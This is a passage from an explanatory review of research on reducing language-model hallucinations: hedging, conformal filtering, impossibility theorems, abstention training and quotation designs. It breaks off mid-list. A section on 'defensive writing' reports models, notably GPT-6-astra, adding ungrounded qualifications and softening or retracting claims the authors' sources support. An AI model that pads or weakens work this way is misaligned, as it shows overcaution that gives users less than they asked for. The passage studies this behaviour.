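Hedges help the reader if they vary from answer to answer, and Yona and colleagues agree that hedging everything equally gives no useful signal. But hedges that follow the model's confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones no better than that confidence does. With an AUROC of 0.71, the model would still hedge many right answers and state some wrong ones without a hedge. At very low confidence, a hedged answer is hardly useful. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model answering that it is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday.

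The main benefit of graded hedges is that readers can choose their own thresholds. A model that abstains applies the same cut-off to everyone, whereas graded hedges let someone settling a bet accept an answer given with 60% confidence that a pharmacist would refuse. This only works if readers notice the hedges and interpret them sensibly, which theory can't establish.

Hedging doesn't help with errors a model makes with full confidence. If a perfectly faithful model gives the same wrong birth year ten times out of ten, its internal confidence is 1, so it will state the error without a hedge. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" but still count them as hallucinations, and say that only better knowledge can remove them. Such mistakes could be more harmful in a model that hedges well elsewhere, because readers would have good reason to trust its unhedged claims.

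The researchers also respond to the objection that users prefer decisive answers. They say that their proposal covers factual questions, not creative work, and that a model can flag a single date or line of code as uncertain without hedging the whole response. Some people worry that work on hedging will slow work on accuracy, and the researchers answer that models need both.

A more fundamental objection is that models may already represent whether a statement is true, and researchers just need better ways to read that representation. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is right. If probes became good enough, a model could withhold its wrong answers and keep nearly all its right ones, and the trade-off would mostly vanish. Yona and colleagues doubt this, because probes trained on one kind of question tend to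 do poorly on others, and models trained to confess deliberate rule-breaking did not learn to confess hallucinations. They also think a single internal signal for truth is unlikely to cover every obscure fact.

Their evidence shows that current probes fall short, but it doesn't rule out better ones. A probe only needs to detect that the model is guessing, for instance, rather than find the missing birthday, and guessing may well be detectable in the model's internal state. A falsehood that the model learned from its training text as fact is harder to detect, because the model may represent it internally just as it represents knowledge.

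### Conformal factuality

A system can delete a doubtful claim instead of hedging it. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a method for deciding how much to delete so that what remains has a chosen probability of being entirely correct.

A model splits each answer into separate claims, and a scoring method rates how reliable each one seems. One such method generates five more answers to the same question and counts how many repeat the claim. People then label the claims in a set of sample answers. For each sample answer, the researchers find the lowest cut-off score that would remove every wrong claim. They sort these cut-offs from lowest to highest and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where *n* is the number of sample answers and *α* is the permitted failure rate. The system then deletes every claim in a new answer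 that scores below this cut-off and joins the rest into a paragraph.

With 30 sample answers and an 80% target, 31 × 0.8 = 24.8, which rounds up to 25, so the system uses the 25th cut-off. If the new question resembles the samples, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to fall at any of the 31 places in the ranking. The 25th is therefore strict enough with a probability of at least 25/31, or about 81%. A 95% target requires the 30th cut-off, the strictest in the sample. A 97% target would require a 31st, which doesn't exist, so the system would have to delete everything.

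The guarantee requires the new questions and sample questions to be *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. It also requires correct labels and a final step that adds no new claims. It holds on average over questions, so a system could meet a 90% target overall and still fail on most questions about an obscure subject. The guarantee holds even if the scoring method is poor at separating true claims from false ones, but here too, the system then deletes more true claims to reach the same target.

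Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of GPT-4 biographies with no wrong claims from roughly a quarter to about 80% by removing around half of the claims. In a paragraph about the journalist Michael Valpy, their system kept his employer and his books but removed his date of birth and a claim about award nominations. On general questions, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. They used only 50 inputs for each kind of task.

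Deleting claims doesn't work well when the answer is a single fact. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, make the claim less specific instead. They sample many answers to a question and group those with the same meaning. Starting from the most common group, they add neighbouring groups until the set is large enough to meet a target, then have a model write a claim that covers the set. If most of the answers date Brexit to 2020 but some give 2019, the claim might be "around 2020". With rewriting, their small model was more accurate than GPT-4o on a difficult set of questions. However, they chose measures that do not penalise general answers, so some of that accuracy comes from claiming less.

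With a strict target, conformal filtering can remove every claim from most answers. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, applied it to GPT-6 Luna in a system that searches for documents and decides when to search again. At a 95% target, only 51% of answers to one set of trivia questions had any claims left. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the figure was 17%.

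The usual success rate hides this loss because it counts a blank answer as fully supported. Before filtering, about 65 of every 100 Natural Questions answers were fully supported. After filtering, about 83 were blank, 15 were fully supported and 2 were not, which the standard formula counts as 98% success. The filter improved the answers that survived, 89% of which were fully supported, but readers got far fewer good answers. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a more extreme result for the older GPT-4o-mini. On one set of questions, 97.2% of the filtered answers counted as fully supported, but only 10.8% were not blank, and 78.5% of those were fully supported.

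These losses are not inherent to the method. Rehman and Yeh tested 60 questions from each set and scored claims by their similarity in meaning to the retrieved passages, which is a weak sign of whether the passages support them. A better score would probably keep more claims.

The guarantee can also fail when its assumptions don't hold. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and filtered answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Correctness could fall below the target, most severely on mathematics problems. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar falsehoods to the sample answers restored the guarantee but left many more answers blank. A developer who changes the model, or whose users start asking different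 questions, would therefore need to label new samples.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Several papers prove that hallucination is inevitable in some sense, but what that means depends on how they define it. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a program that returns an output for every input, and the truth as a function that assigns exactly one correct output to each input. Any other output counts as a hallucination.

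Their proof starts from a list of models and a list of inputs. They define the correct output for the first input to differ from the first model's output, the correct output for the second input to differ from the second model's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. A refinement makes each model wrong on infinitely many inputs.

So for any model there is some possible truth function that it gets wrong infinitely often. This doesn't mean that the function resembles anything people ask about, or that errors are common. The model need not even say anything false, because "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else. Yona and colleagues cite this theorem to support their case, but their evidence on AUROC is far more relevant to a model that can decline to answer.

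A model can make errors on infinitely many inputs and still make them extremely rarely. For example, a model that failed only on questions longer than a million pages would fail on infinitely many inputs, but no user would ever enter one. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that with enough good training data and a suitable training method, the probability of an error can be made as small as one likes. This is possible in principle, but developers may not be able to collect enough data to achieve it.

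*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under its conditions, a model's combined answer is more confident than its parts justify. The paper states that the answer may still be true.

Kalai and colleagues give a statistical bound that is closer to practice. It covers facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, and *base models*, which have been through pretraining but no later training. It draws on an idea of Alan Turing's: the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get roughly 20% or more of birthdays wrong. In full, with at least 99% probability:

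Error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/(wrong answers available) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

Here N is the number of training examples, each birthday has 364 possible wrong answers, and miscalibration is the mismatch between the probabilities the model assigns to pieces of text and how often such text occurs in the training data. With 100 million examples and no miscalibration, the corrections total about 2 percentage points, so the bound is 18%. Pretraining pushes miscalibration towards zero, but later training can increase it, which weakens the bound. The researchers point out that a system with a fixed list of questions and answers, plus a calculator, could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate.

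The option to decline also lets a model avoid errors on the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses his result to show that a language model must make infinitely many errors on such questions. But the theorem allows the model only two outputs, "stops" and "doesn't stop". If the model could also answer "I don't know", it could avoid every error by declining every question.

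Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, proves a limit on systems that may decline to answer. It applies to formal theories rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem, including ordinary arithmetic, in which some statements can be neither proved nor disproved. No program that always returns an output can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one, even if it may decline all the others. To avoid errors, such a program must therefore decline some statements that can be proved or disproved. The theorem does not show how many such statements people would actually ask about. The limit does not apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where an algorithm can in principle answer every question correctly.

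## Experiments with abstaining and hedged wording

A short instruction to abstain can remove almost every unsupported answer in a test. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) gave three older GPT models 50 questions with accompanying text. The text contained the answer to ten of them. The correct response to the other 40 was to abstain, because the text lacked the answer or two sources contradicted each other. Some of these 40 also came with a demand for a confident reply.

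Without an instruction to abstain, GPT-4o hallucinated on 30% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini on 38%, and GPT-3.5-turbo, the weakest of the three, on 50%. When the prompt told the models to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and to 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also each declined one of the ten answerable questions, but ten questions are too few to estimate how often this would usually happen.

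The mix of questions favours abstention. A program that declined every question would have had a hallucination rate of 0% and an accuracy of 80%, because correct abstentions count as accurate. In ordinary use, where most questions have an answer in the documents, wrongly declining one in ten would be a much more serious fault.

Hintsanen also gave the models 100 questions with no supporting text and instructed them to abstain. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained every time, and GPT-3.5-turbo abstained 62 times. Any answer counted as a hallucination, even a true one, so the test measures instruction-following more than truthfulness.

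Hintsanen also tried replacing the instruction with a software gate that blocks an answer if it changes when the task is repeated or the question reworded, or if it shares few words with the supplied text. The gate let through the answers to every answerable question. But when two sources conflicted, the GPT-4o models often kept giving one source's answer, so the gate missed 70% of these errors. Adding the gate to the instruction did not improve either GPT-4o model's results on the 50 questions.

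### Abstention rates and hallucination rates

Two models that seem to know about the same amount can have very different hallucination rates if one abstains more. For *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) had 25 models write about 200 words on each of a random set of subjects from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each question asked for three facts, such as Robin Williams's occupation, birthplace and children. Software separated out the abstentions and compared the other responses with the subject's Wikipedia description. It labelled those that resembled the description closely enough "aligned" and the rest hallucinations, then checked the three facts in the aligned responses.

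Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave aligned responses to 38.8% of the questions, which the researchers take as a sign that the models have equally broad knowledge. Llama abstained on 31% and hallucinated on 30%, while Gemma abstained on 3% and hallucinated on 59%. Since the aligned shares are equal, the 29-point gap in hallucination must match the gap in abstention.

When the models attempted an answer, 44% of Llama's responses and 60% of Gemma's were hallucinations. Llama's rate may be lower because it was good at declining questions it would have got wrong. Or Llama may be more accurate than Gemma overall, in which case it would have answered some of the declined questions correctly. The test cannot separate these explanations because it did not include Llama's answers to the questions it declined.

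Even in the aligned responses, about half of the requested facts were wrong or missing for both models. The software that sorted the responses agreed with human judges only 79% of the time.

A model that abstains often can still hallucinate in many of the answers it gives. GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of the questions and GPT-5-mini declined 50%, but GPT-oss-20B hallucinated in 50% of its attempts, compared with 8% for GPT-5-mini. GPT-4.1 declined almost no questions. Per 100 questions, it gave about 89 aligned responses and 11 hallucinations, while GPT-5-mini gave about 46 and 4. GPT-5-mini therefore gave 7 fewer hallucinations but also 43 fewer aligned responses.

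### Comparing methods at the same answer rate

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, show why comparing error rates can mislead when models answer different shares of questions. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%. But the second might also be 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Researchers have to compare the models' errors at the same answer rate to find out which is better at abstaining.

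In *selective answering*, the model answers every question and a separate program withholds answers with a confidence score below a cut-off. The answer rate is easy to change by moving the cut-off. *Abstention training* instead teaches the model itself when to decline. TruthRL, a leading method, uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher reward. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −1.

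Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, without giving them documents. They compared three kinds of abstention training with selective answering, each time setting the cut-off for selective answering to match the trained model's answer rate. R-Tuning trains on examples that include "I don't know" as the right response, and UCPO is a reinforcement-learning method that varies the reward for abstaining. The table shows the average percentage of answers that were wrong. Its last column covers models first trained for accuracy alone.

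| Abstention training | Errors after this training | Errors at the same answer rate, untrained model with a filter | Errors at the same answer rate, accuracy-trained model with a filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 23.6 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL | 26.9 | 31.3 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 24.6 | 22.6 |

For the untrained model, the filter used semantic entropy, which measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question several times. This simple filter beat R-Tuning and UCPO but scored about 4 points below TruthRL.

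The researchers then asked whether TruthRL was better at choosing what to decline or just better at answering. They split the remaining errors as follows:

Errors left = original errors − net answers corrected − wrong answers withheld

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. If a filter withholds 30 answers and 24 of those are wrong, 16 errors remain among the 70 answers given, an error rate of 23%. If training also corrects 4 of those 16 errors, the rate drops to 17%, although the model is no better at choosing what to withhold.

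TruthRL did better than the semantic entropy filter because its training also taught the model to answer more questions correctly. The two methods were about equally good at choosing which answers to withhold. The original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those the filter declined.

This suggested training a model only to answer accurately and adding a filter afterwards. In the table's last column, the filter was a probe of the model's internal activity. The combination's error rate was 1.5 points lower on average than TruthRL's, across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. This narrow lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model of the three. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points on average.

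Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining and retraining the model moved its answer rate by less than 5 points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. The filter is easier to adjust, because a developer can choose a different answer rate for each use without retraining. However, accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, so the researchers had to refit the probe on answers labelled right or wrong.

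A filter fitted to one kind of question may also fail on another. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a component to recognise when Qwen3-14B's answers to trivia questions were right. They used confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%. On new trivia questions, the system answered 31% and got 14.5% of those wrong. A simpler filter using the original model's own confidence answered 20% and got 23% of those wrong.

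On NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, the grader marked 43% of the answers that the trained component released as wrong. With points deducted for errors, the system scored slightly worse than one that never answered. The grading, which required an exact match with a listed answer, was probably too harsh. A review of 150 responses found that the grader had rejected 40 correct ones, and with those corrected, the score was too close to zero to show whether the system did better or worse than never answering. The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B itself to abstain, using four versions of reinforcement learning, but the differences between versions were too inconsistent across repeated runs to tell which was best.

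### Internal confidence and stated thresholds

A model that abstains when told to may be responding to its own uncertainty, or to something more superficial, such as the topic. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They first made each model choose an answer and recorded the probability it assigned to that choice, adjusted to match its success rate. They then asked the same questions with an option to abstain.

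GPT-4o's recorded confidence predicted whether it would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording, or how easily a search could find relevant information. The model had an even chance of abstaining when its confidence was around 77%.

Letting GPT-4o abstain removed more right answers than wrong ones. When it had to answer, it got 64 of every 100 questions right and 36 wrong. With the option to abstain, it got 30 right and 13 wrong and declined 57. The prompt encouraged abstaining with a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did.

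To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They compared its activity on questions where it was more and less confident, then added or subtracted the difference while it answered new questions. Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time with no alteration, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

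This is good evidence that the internal signal controls abstention, but the signal poorly predicted which answers were right. Between the two extremes, the accuracy of the answers Gemma gave changed only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Pushing Gemma towards low confidence therefore removed about 29 wrong answers and 30 right ones per 100 questions.

Models follow a stated confidence threshold only loosely. Kumaran and colleagues told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. The models abstained more often at higher thresholds. But when GPT-4o was 80% confident, it had an even chance of abstaining at a threshold of about 46%. A model following the instruction would have answered every time. DeepSeek gave roughly equal weight to its confidence and the threshold, GPT-4o and Qwen gave more weight to confidence, and Gemma gave more to the threshold.

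The wording of the instruction also mattered. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tested 20 paraphrases, 13 of which made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%, and used the one with the highest rate. The models in this experiment are older, but Terven and colleagues had similar trouble with Qwen3-14B. Given thresholds of 65% and 85% and no further training, it answered 79% of the trivia questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong under the strict grading. A developer who writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" should therefore check how often the resulting answers are right.

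### Measuring whether hedges match confidence

When a model hedges, the reader still gets an answer, but the wording has to convey the uncertainty. The faithfulness score described earlier is 1 minus the average gap between how decisive the wording sounds and how consistent the model's repeated answers are. cMFG is the version of this score that gives every level of confidence equal weight.

A model that never hedges gets a cMFG of 0.5, which usually indicates that wording and confidence are unrelated. Its gap is 0.1 when its confidence is 0.9, and 0.9 when its confidence is 0.1, so the average is 0.5. However, a model that put the same middling hedge on every claim would have an average gap of only 0.25 and score 0.75, even though its hedges would give the reader no information. It is therefore important to check that the gap is small at every level of confidence.

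Models may use hedges consistently but mean something different by them than people do. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, a reader could learn to interpret it. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this by calculating the average internal confidence behind each hedge for 13 models on 11 sets of questions.

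Within one set of questions, a hedge's average predicted the model's confidence fairly well, with typical errors of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29 when the researchers applied the average to a different set. The averages for different hedges were also close together, so a change from "probably" to "possibly" often revealed little about the model's confidence.

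Most models ranked the hedges in a similar order across tasks, but this was partly because the researchers counted the absence of a hedge as one of the markers. Without that marker, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For these models, whether they hedge is more informative than which hedge they use. Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, as its correlation hardly changed.

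### Prompting and training for better hedges

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to make a model's wording better match its uncertainty, using ten sets of questions. MetaFaith is a prompting method that draws on metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT) trains the model on example sentences with suitable hedges. The researchers' own method has a training stage followed by a rewriting stage.

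In the training stage, the model writes several answers to a question and attaches a confidence score to each sentence. It earns a reward when these scores match its internal confidence. It also earns rewards for correct answers, for scores that match its actual accuracy, and for following the format. The model also predicts how well its scores match its internal confidence. Among answers with an above-average match, the "metacognitive feedback" gives extra training weight to those with more accurate predictions.

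In the rewriting stage, a second model receives the answer and, for each sentence, a list of hedges that match its confidence score. It chooses among them and edits the text to read naturally. Developers can change the hedging style without retraining. The table gives the results for hedges in words, measured with a revised score, cMFG*, so they are not directly comparable with older cMFG results.

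| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Qwen3-8B: accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Metacognitive training and rewriting | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

Prompting made the hedges somewhat more faithful but lowered accuracy by 3 or 4 points. FUT had no effect on Llama's accuracy but cut Qwen's by 17 points. The researchers' method improved faithfulness most and did not reduce accuracy. Its accuracy gains probably come from the reward for correct answers, so they are not evidence that hedging makes a model more accurate.

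The feedback itself seems to improve faithfulness. Qwen's numerical confidence scores reached a faithfulness of 0.83 with feedback, but only 0.51 after the same training without it. For Llama the difference was smaller, 0.84 against 0.77. The researchers also checked, on one set of questions, whether the trained models' scores matched their internal confidence at every level. They did so about equally well throughout, which would not be possible if the models gave every answer the same moderate hedge.

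With the MetaFaith prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, so the small trained models were better at showing their uncertainty. But they were much less accurate. Llama got 41% of the questions right after training, compared with 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A reader who wants correct answers would be better off with Gemini, even though its hedges are less faithful.

### Defensive writing

When writing reports and papers, a model often has to qualify claims about evidence rather than recall single facts. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models add qualifications that the evidence does not call for. They define "defensive writing" as changes that narrow or question an author's claims without support in the model's source material.

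They took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that first appeared online before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The paragraphs compared the work with earlier research, stated its contributions, analysed results or discussed what they meant. Twelve models rewrote each paragraph so that it would "hold up under peer review". Each model received only the paragraph and a description of where it came in the paper.

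Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then compared each sentence of the rewrite with the original paragraph. It counted a qualification as *ungrounded* if it did any of the following:

- said that the results do not show something, or told readers how to interpret them
- raised a limitation or alternative explanation that the original did not contain
- restricted a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them

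In the earlier blood-pressure example, "the study had no control group" would be a grounded limitation if the source mentioned it. "Differences in diet may explain the result" would be ungrounded if the source never mentioned diet, even if the point is sensible. DeepSeek also tracked what happened to each of the authors' claims. A claim was *softened* if the rewrite made it more tentative or limited it to the tested conditions, and *retracted* if the rewrite denied that the authors' original claim had been shown.

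To check the coding, the researchers inserted sentences of known types into the original paragraphs. DeepSeek flagged 97% of the ungrounded qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the ordinary claims and grounded limitations. The table shows the results for all the paragraphs.

| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – |
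| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.08 | 14% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.07 | 15% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.14 | 20% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

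GPT-6-astra stands out on all three measures. Its 7.9% is 38 of the authors' 482 claims, and it retracted at least one claim in about 40% of the paragraphs that analysed results. GPT-5.1 and later versions ran with high reasoning effort, so the rise from the oldest models to the newest may be partly due to that setting.

The models also wrote paragraphs from scratch, using sheets that listed a paper's methods and results but left out the authors' interpretations. The prompt did not mention peer review. GPT-6-astra again added the most ungrounded qualifications, with at least one in every discussion paragraph. The sheets included every result, even the unfavourable ones, so missing results do not explain these qualifications.

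### How the request changes the result

When the researchers asked the models only to polish the paragraph, all 12 stayed close to the authors' own rate of ungrounded qualifications. The researchers then tried a range of requests on six of the models, with a rule against adding new results or citations. The table gives GPT-6-astra's results.

| Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---:|---:|
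| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
| Maximise the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| The same, with a warning that reviewers are harsh | 33% | 5.8% |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |

Asking for scientific accuracy led to about as many retractions as asking for text that would survive peer review. The effect therefore doesn't depend on mentioning a reviewer, although naming a reviewer's concerns had the strongest effect. The last request in the table roughly halved both retractions and ungrounded qualifications, compared with the peer-review request run at the same time. For careful but direct prose, it might therefore be better to ask for claims that match the evidence than for text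 that can withstand criticism. The researchers ran the last two requests on only three models.

The effect grew when the models criticised their own work. Each model reviewed a paragraph, then revised it in response to the review. After one round, GPT-6-astra had retracted 25% of the authors' claims, GPT-5.6-sol 18% and GPT-5.5 11%, but Claude Opus 5.5 only 1%. After three rounds, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length. Some added caution was inevitable because the models had to address the criticisms without running new experiments.

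### Whether the caution was justified

A model given one paragraph is not shown the rest of the paper, so a qualification can be ungrounded in the paragraph but justified by the paper, or the reverse. Two PhD students checked for this by reading the full papers without knowing which model or request had produced each rewrite. The rewrites they checked came from the request to address a reviewer's concerns, so their findings may not apply to the 7.9% of claims retracted under the original request.

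The students examined 58 claims from GPT-6-astra's rewrites. They agreed that 18 had been retracted, and both judged 13 of those retractions warranted and one unnecessary. They disagreed about the other four. None of the 18 retracted claims was one that both students thought the paper supported. In one warranted retraction, the authors had attributed a result to shorter texts being simpler without separating length from the other differences between their datasets.

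GPT-6-astra also weakened some sound claims. The students agreed that four of the claims it changed had been fully supported, and judged all four changes unnecessary. For example, one paper's readability scores confirmed that summaries from the journal *eLife* simplify more, but the rewrite said that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

The added qualifications were less useful than the retractions. The two students checked 60 of them and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. They disagreed about the other five. A redundant qualification is true but adds nothing for a careful reader, often because the authors had already limited the claim. Of the 60, 12 came from GPT-5.5, 12 from Claude Opus 5.5 and the rest from GPT-6-astra.

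The rise in qualifications is hard to call simply good or bad. Most of the retractions corrected real overstatements, so some rewrites were better supported than the originals, but most of the added qualifications only made the text longer. A count of unsupported claims would show the benefit of the corrections but not the harm of the padding.

The retraction rates are uncertain. DeepSeek marked 46 of the 58 claims as retracted, while the students marked only 28, even counting claims that just one student called a retraction. But two other models that repeated the tracking on a sample found more retractions than DeepSeek did. All three models found the most retractions in GPT-6-astra's rewrites, so its rank is more certain than its exact percentage. Each model that rewrote the paragraphs produced only one version of each, and the results may not apply to other fields or to whole papers.

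### What AI reviewers and human readers preferred

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash rate the paragraphs from 1 to 10. On average, they rated GPT-6-astra's rewrites 1.2 points higher overall when it had addressed a reviewer's concerns than when it had only polished the text. Some of that increase could have come from other improvements, so the researchers had Grok 4.7 delete the ungrounded qualifications and change nothing else.

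Both reviewers gave the trimmed paragraphs lower scores. Across 144 pairs of paragraphs from four models, the overall score fell by 0.8 points and the soundness score by 1.1. The overall score fell by 0.4 when the trimming removed few words and by 1.2 when it removed many, so the reviewers may have been reacting partly to the shorter text. Still, the results suggest that a developer who used AI reviews to select or train a writing model could reward qualifications that readers do not need.

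Four senior PhD students read 20 of GPT-6-astra's paragraphs without knowing how they had been produced. Half were in the polished version and half in a more heavily qualified version that addressed a reviewer's concerns. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated the polished paragraphs 5.8 for ease of reading and the qualified ones 5.1. They rated the effort needed to understand the text 2.6 for the polished paragraphs and 3.6 for the qualified ones. They also thought the authors sounded less certain in the qualified paragraphs, giving them an average of 3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the polished ones.

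The readers answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the extra qualifications did not stop them from finding the basic facts. The questions were too easy to reveal smaller differences in understanding. Because the comparison was between whole rewrites, other changes to the text may have contributed to the lower ratings. There were only four readers, all computer scientists, so their responses are weak evidence of how the general public would respond. Larger studies have examined that question.

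## Experiments with direct quotation

Unlike a hedge, which is a warning to be careful, a direct quotation gives readers evidence they can check. Software can compare the quoted words with the source to establish whether the quote is real, but this doesn't show whether the quote supports the claim beside it.

### Three designs

In a *quote-first* design, the model copies the passages relevant to a question from the documents, then writes its answer from those passages. Anthropic recommends this approach for long documents. Software can discard any copied passage that doesn't match the documents, but this check doesn't show whether the model missed an important passage or whether its answer goes beyond the passages it copied.

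In a *quote-per-claim* design, the model writes an answer and attaches a quote to each claim. Software can confirm that each claim has a quote and that the quote is exact, but not that the quote supports the claim. A model that writes the claim first and then looks for a quote may use the closest match it finds, even if that quote doesn't support the claim.

A *span-only* design shows the reader only source text. A search program finds documents, a model marks the passages, or spans, that answer the question, and software displays them. The model writes no sentences, so it cannot misquote or paraphrase badly. It can still mark the wrong passage or end a span just before an important qualification.

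Models have been trained to quote sources since at least 2022, when *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues) introduced GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model trained to follow each answer with an exact quote from a web page. Human raters found 80% of its answers to a set of search queries both plausible and supported by the quote. For questions that called for an explanation, the figure was 67%.

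### Keeping the wording exact

Models do not always copy quotes accurately. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes a test on ten interview transcripts in which models listed parents' concerns with a quote for each. The instruction asked for concerns drawn from the parents' own words but did not require exact copying. DeepSeek-V3.2 copied 95% of its quotes exactly and Llama-4-Maverick 94%, compared with 47% for GPT-5.4 and 41% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Ignoring punctuation raised the last two scores to 59%. Ten transcripts are too few to rank the models, but the low scores show why developers need software to check the quotes.

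Software can also prevent misquotation while the model is writing. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system for fields such as aircraft maintenance, where staff must follow approved manuals exactly. Once the model writes an opening square bracket, the software allows only tokens that continue a passage in the documents, or the closing bracket. If the source contains "fell by 6 mmHg" and the model has written "fell by" inside the brackets, it can continue with "6" but not "8", unless "fell by 8" appears elsewhere in the documents.

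Earlier systems that mixed quotation with free writing produced exact quotes less than 40% of the time in technical fields. The new system's quotes were almost always exact. It also gave more exactly correct answers, but scored lower on fluency. The guarantee covers only the text inside the brackets, and the text around them is unrestricted. If the model starts a quote that the documents do not contain, the restriction could also steer it into a real passage that begins the same way.

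### From citation to full support

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can support every clinical claim with an exact quote. They used four American guidelines, on blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. A model wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections, making 222 in total. One question asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the advice with a patient.

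The researchers selected guideline sections for each question once and gave the same sections to all 14 models, so differences in search could not affect the comparison. The prompt asked for two or three short sentences, with a short exact quote after each claim. The answers then went through four checks:

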